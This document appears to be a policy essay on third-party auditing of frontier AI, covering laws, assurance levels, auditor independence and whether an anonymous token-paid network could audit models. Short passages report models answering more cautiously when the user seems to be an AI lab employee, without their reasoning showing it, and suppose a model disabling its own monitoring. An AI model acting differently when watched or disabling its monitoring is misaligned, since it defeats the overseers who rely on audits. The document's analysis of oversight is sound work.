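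California's new law AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and prohibits anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The ban's scope depends on what counts as an audit, but an unregistered network that sold safety certificates in California would be taking a legal risk. Virginia is studying a licensing system, and a draft federal bill would have the US government license auditors.

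### European rules and international guidance

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. If they sign it, developers of the most capable models agree to have independent external evaluators test those models. They may skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. A qualified evaluator needs expertise in the risk being tested, experience in testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets.

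The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. Its draft rules would let it inspect model parameters, the computers that run the model and anything else the developer's employees can access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, supports this because testing a model only through its ordinary interface can miss some of the most serious risks.

Government institutes from nine countries and the EU completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls these evaluators crucial to the trusted adoption of advanced AI. AISI, the network's British member, expects shared practices to make different evaluators' results easier to compare.

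Developers describe a more limited role for outsiders. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that a developer's own staff typically assess a model's dangerous abilities first and its safeguards second. When the developer considers it appropriate, it may then bring in outsiders to confirm a result, test the model with independent methods or supply expertise its staff lack.

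### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. A higher level doesn't mean a company is safer, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that the company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
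|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, and a few internal documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, logs, decision records and staff across the company | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
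| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that involves tampered monitoring equipment or several colluding parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware and facilities, with surprise inspections | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered the two highest levels not yet feasible in January 2026. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

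They want auditors to examine whole companies because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. A company might have its public chatbot audited while its staff use a riskier version. It might also relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool after the audit. A network with access only to the public chatbot would miss the staff version, even if its validators were honest.

A subnet could afford some of the cheaper audits. An average Bittensor subnet's miners, validators and delegators together receive about $1.3 million a year at the December 2026 token price, by the earlier rough estimates. That would cover two to four AAL-1 audits if all of it went to testing. But much of it goes to people for holding stake, and TAO lost more than half its value between March and December. A multiyear AAL-3 audit would need steadier funding.

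### Six requirements

These laws, promises and proposals can be reduced to six requirements. No single document contains all of them.

| Requirement | Who asks for it | Does an anonymous network meet it? | Changes that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known identity and competence | Illinois, California, the EU code | No | Named and accredited validators |
| Independence | The accord, Illinois, the EU code | Outsiders can't tell | Disclosure of holdings, and pay in dollars |
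| Access to non-public models and information | Illinois, the draft EU rules, every AAL | No | Secure hardware, for the model only |
| Confidentiality | The EU code, Brundage and colleagues | No | Secure hardware and a small, vetted group |
| Documented methods | Illinois, Brundage and colleagues | Partly | Publishing the prompts, replies and scoring rules |
| Liability for errors | Mostly indirect, through signatures, contracts and accreditation | No | A legal entity, deposits and a human appeal body |

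### Identity and liability

When an audit report names the auditor, readers can check the auditor's qualifications, and a court can find the auditor if something goes wrong. The auditor also has a reputation to protect. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that experts with public reputations are harder to pressure or win over quietly, and that pools of anonymous raters lack this protection. Forum AI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells evaluations by such experts, but the point is reasonable.

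A subnet could keep its miners anonymous and admit only named, accredited organizations as validators. This would be hard to enforce on Bittensor, where stake determines who may submit scores. If the accredited organizations held 40% of a subnet's stake, anonymous holders of the other 60% could outvote them. The organizations would have to buy a majority of the stake, or the subnet's owner would have to collect their scores outside the chain and have the validators' software copy them. Either approach could produce a credible result, but the network's open vote would no longer contribute to it.

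Current rules cover an auditor's identity in more detail than its liability. The Illinois penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to developers. An auditor risks a lawsuit or the loss of its reputation, as happened to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

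A Bittensor validator that approves a dangerous model keeps its stake. Named validators could instead post deposits, and a human appeal body, like the reviewers proposed for disputed bets, could decide when to confiscate them. The appeal body would need the validator's records as well as the score to judge whether the validator was careless or unlucky. It would also need the legal power to make someone pay for damage beyond the deposit.

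### Access and secrecy

Even at AAL-1, an auditor needs to test several versions of a model and turn off the filters that block dangerous requests and replies. A developer can't prudently give strangers that access, because they could use the unfiltered model to cause harm. Secure hardware could let a network run a fixed test on such a model without revealing its parameters, but it wouldn't help with the documents and interviews that higher levels require.

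Interviews with staff may matter most. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. Anonymous validators can't ask an engineer why a company overruled its safety team, or make the engineer an enforceable promise of confidentiality.

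Opening the network to more testers also makes dangerous test material more likely to leak. If each of 20 people independently has a 1% chance of leaking a set of questions about biological weapons, the chance of a leak is 18%. With 128 people, the most validators a subnet can have, it is 72%. Export controls may also restrict which nationals can see certain information, and the nationalities of participants in an anonymous network are unknown. An enclave can hide the questions from the validators who run the test, but the people who write the questions will still see them.

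This requirement conflicts with open membership. A network could let anyone test how easily a chatbot insults its users and reserve tests of biological or nuclear knowledge for a small, vetted group, but that group would be doing the work of a conventional evaluator.

### Documented methods

A token-paid network could meet this requirement most easily. Its scoring rules are already software, commit-reveal can show when each participant fixed a result, and cryptographic proofs can confirm what a model answered. Bittensor's ledger records only the scores, so a subnet would also have to publish its prompts and the replies, at least once it stops using those prompts. Some conventional audits would be harder to check because the developer can redact the published report.

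However, a well-documented test can still be a poor one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains very hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to change their methods and scope when they find something unexpected. A payment formula makes this difficult. If a subnet pays for prompts that produce forbidden instructions, a miner who notices the model disabling its own monitoring would earn nothing for reporting it. The subnet's owner could add a discretionary prize for unforeseen findings, but someone would have to decide which findings deserve it.

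### Conventional auditors have conflicts too

Conventional auditors also fall short of these requirements, especially independence, since the developer usually pays them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has published a standard called AEF-1 to address such conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in the standard.

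AEF-1 covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years. A member of the team assessing Anthropic for the nonprofit evaluator METR was talking to Anthropic about a job, and the team could still answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this case, so readers could learn of the conflict even though the checklist didn't require METR to disclose it.

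AEF-1 also bars a developer from controlling its evaluator, but it doesn't bar a competitor from doing so. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that the company Goodfire would assess its work from inside. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still owns a stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent the assessment. Bak-Coleman doesn't show that either relationship changed a result, but objects that readers can't tell whether one did.

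Concerns about evaluators extend beyond financial ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been criticized for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of internal risk teams. Chiodo warned that such evaluators would come to see the staff almost as friends and find it hard to criticize the company. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, told Krywko that the arrangement would be "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic would let its evaluators publish their findings but could redact sensitive or proprietary details. Amodei has said the company couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Chiodo and Edwards aren't reassured, and Edwards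 expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial rather than technical.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) acknowledges that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. A fair comparison is therefore between a token-paid network and named, often skilled auditors whose clients have considerable power over them.

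A token-paid network has an advantage in funding. Brundage and colleagues require that the money for an AAL-3 audit come from someone other than the company under audit. Newly issued tokens meet that condition as long as the developer doesn't buy the subnet's tokens or pay for its services. A conventional evaluator could also meet it, with less disruption. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading developers pay into a common fund for assessments. That would make an evaluator less dependent on any one developer, though the industry as a whole would still supply the money.

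Anonymity can also help a tester, because a stranger with an ordinary account is harder to tell from a customer than a known auditor is. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. When a user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious. The effects were small on average, but newer models' visible reasoning no longer shows that they have recognized the user.

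### Are tokens a conflict of interest?

Paying an evaluator in tokens instead of a developer's fee removes one conflict of interest but can create others. Suppose a validator holds 10% of an average subnet's tokens. By rough December estimates, those tokens are worth about $490,000 and the validator earns about $180 a day. If an unwelcome finding drove away a large customer and the token's price fell by 10%, the validator would lose $49,000, or about nine months of earnings. It therefore has a reason to keep customers happy, as does an auditor who hopes for another contract.

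Holders of TAO also have a financial interest in the success of Bittensor's own AI projects, so they have a conflict of interest when they evaluate a model from one of those projects or from a competitor such as OpenAI or Google. The size of the conflict depends on how much the finding could move TAO's price. A single jailbreak report would probably have no noticeable effect on the price, but a verdict that blocked a competitor's product might.

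Owning a subnet's tokens wouldn't necessarily break the Illinois rule against a financial interest between auditor and developer, because it isn't the same as owning part of the company being tested. But if the developer secretly held the subnet's tokens, it would partly own its evaluator and have a vote on its own result. A conventional evaluator can at least list its major shareholders, whereas readers can see the wallets on an anonymous network but not who owns them.

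Medicine has a useful precedent for handling conflicts of interest. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, an expert with ties to a company that makes a competing product may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. In Bittensor, by contrast, only people with a stake in the network can vote.

A subnet could reduce these conflicts by paying its judges and holding their deposits in dollars, and by requiring them to disclose any tokens they own. It would then need a source of dollars. If developers supplied the money other than through a common fund, they would be paying their own evaluators, which is the arrangement the subnet was meant to replace.

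### Paying only for failures

Illinois bars audit fees that depend on the findings, while subnets commonly pay miners for each failure they find. Paying per failure seems less worrying than paying for a model's approval, but it can also weaken auditing.

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) study how a government can encourage auditing when it can't tell good auditors from poor ones. They use evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when people copy whatever pays best. If the government mainly rewards auditors for catching unsafe behavior, and companies learn to behave well only when their auditor is thorough, a thorough auditor finds little to report and earns little. Auditors then have no reason to invest in better methods, and a lasting market for audits may never form. Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors for every audit unless they turn out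 to have missed something they should have caught.

Suppose a successful auditor earns 100 tokens, and a thorough audit costs 40 tokens while a cursory one costs 10. Companies behave safely when they expect a thorough audit. They cut corners when they expect a cursory one, because a cursory audit catches them only 30% of the time.

| Payment rule | Thorough auditor's profit | Cursory auditor's profit |
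|---|---|---|
| Pay only for catching a failure | 0 − 40 = −40 | 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 |
| Always pay, unless the auditor missed a failure | 100 − 40 = 60 | 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 |

The second rule favors thorough work, but the table assumes that every missed failure comes to light. If only a fraction $d$ of them do, the cursory auditor's profit is

$$100(1-0.7d)-10,$$

which is less than 60 only if $d$ is above about 43%. Many dangerous abilities might stay hidden for longer than any network would wait. Planted flaws would help.

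A token-paid network could adopt the rule by withholding part of each participant's pay for several months and canceling that part if someone else found a failure the participant should have caught. Human reviewers would have to decide which failures counted. Participants would also need lasting identities or deposits, since anyone who could collect the pay at once and return under a new name would have nothing to lose.

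Bounties for individual failures can work alongside audits, but they are risky as miners' only source of income. As a model improves and failures become harder to find, miners may leave for better-paid work, and the number of reports will fall. Readers could mistake that drop for further safety improvements.

### Work that doesn't require certification

Many of these requirements apply only if the network issues the final verdict. A network could instead supply leads for an accredited evaluator to confirm before anyone relies on them. A miner who finds a jailbreak submits the prompt, software replays it, and the evaluator judges the harm and takes responsibility for the published finding. The miner can stay anonymous because the failure is reproducible.

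The evaluator's time would limit how many reports it could use. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive, 50 are real, and each takes half an hour to review. The evaluator would spend 500 hours finding the 50. If software that replays the prompts could reject 80% of the false reports without rejecting any real ones, the evaluator would have 240 left to review, which would take 120 hours. The subnet could wait to pay miners until the evaluator confirmed their reports, so its validators' votes would no longer decide which reports were real.

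This role matches two of the Frontier Model Forum's reasons for using outsiders, since miners could supply unusual skills and methods that the developer hadn't considered. It is less useful for confirming a developer's claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The role also fits existing audit plans. Brundage and colleagues include limited attacks on a model's safeguards at AAL-1 and expect lead auditors to use subcontractors at higher levels, so a lead auditor could use a subnet as another source of evidence.

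A network could also monitor a model for changes after an audit. Suppose the model refused 97% of a fixed set of harmful requests when the auditor tested it. Each week, 200 miners with ordinary accounts each send five requests drawn at random from a similar set. With 1,000 replies, chance would typically move the measured rate by about half a percentage point, so the network would probably detect a fall to 95%. Because miners could invent replies, the auditor would repeat the test before concluding that the model had become less safe. Brundage and colleagues want this kind of frequent monitoring because an audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

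Testers would need legal protection, since probing a model's safeguards can violate a developer's terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where experts called for such protection and for standardized evaluation practices. Brundage and colleagues would protect only evaluators who act in good faith and follow accepted practices. An anonymous miner might struggle to prove they meet those conditions. An accredited evaluator could help by publishing rules for miners, keeping a sealed record of their tests and sending their reports to the developer under the evaluator's name.
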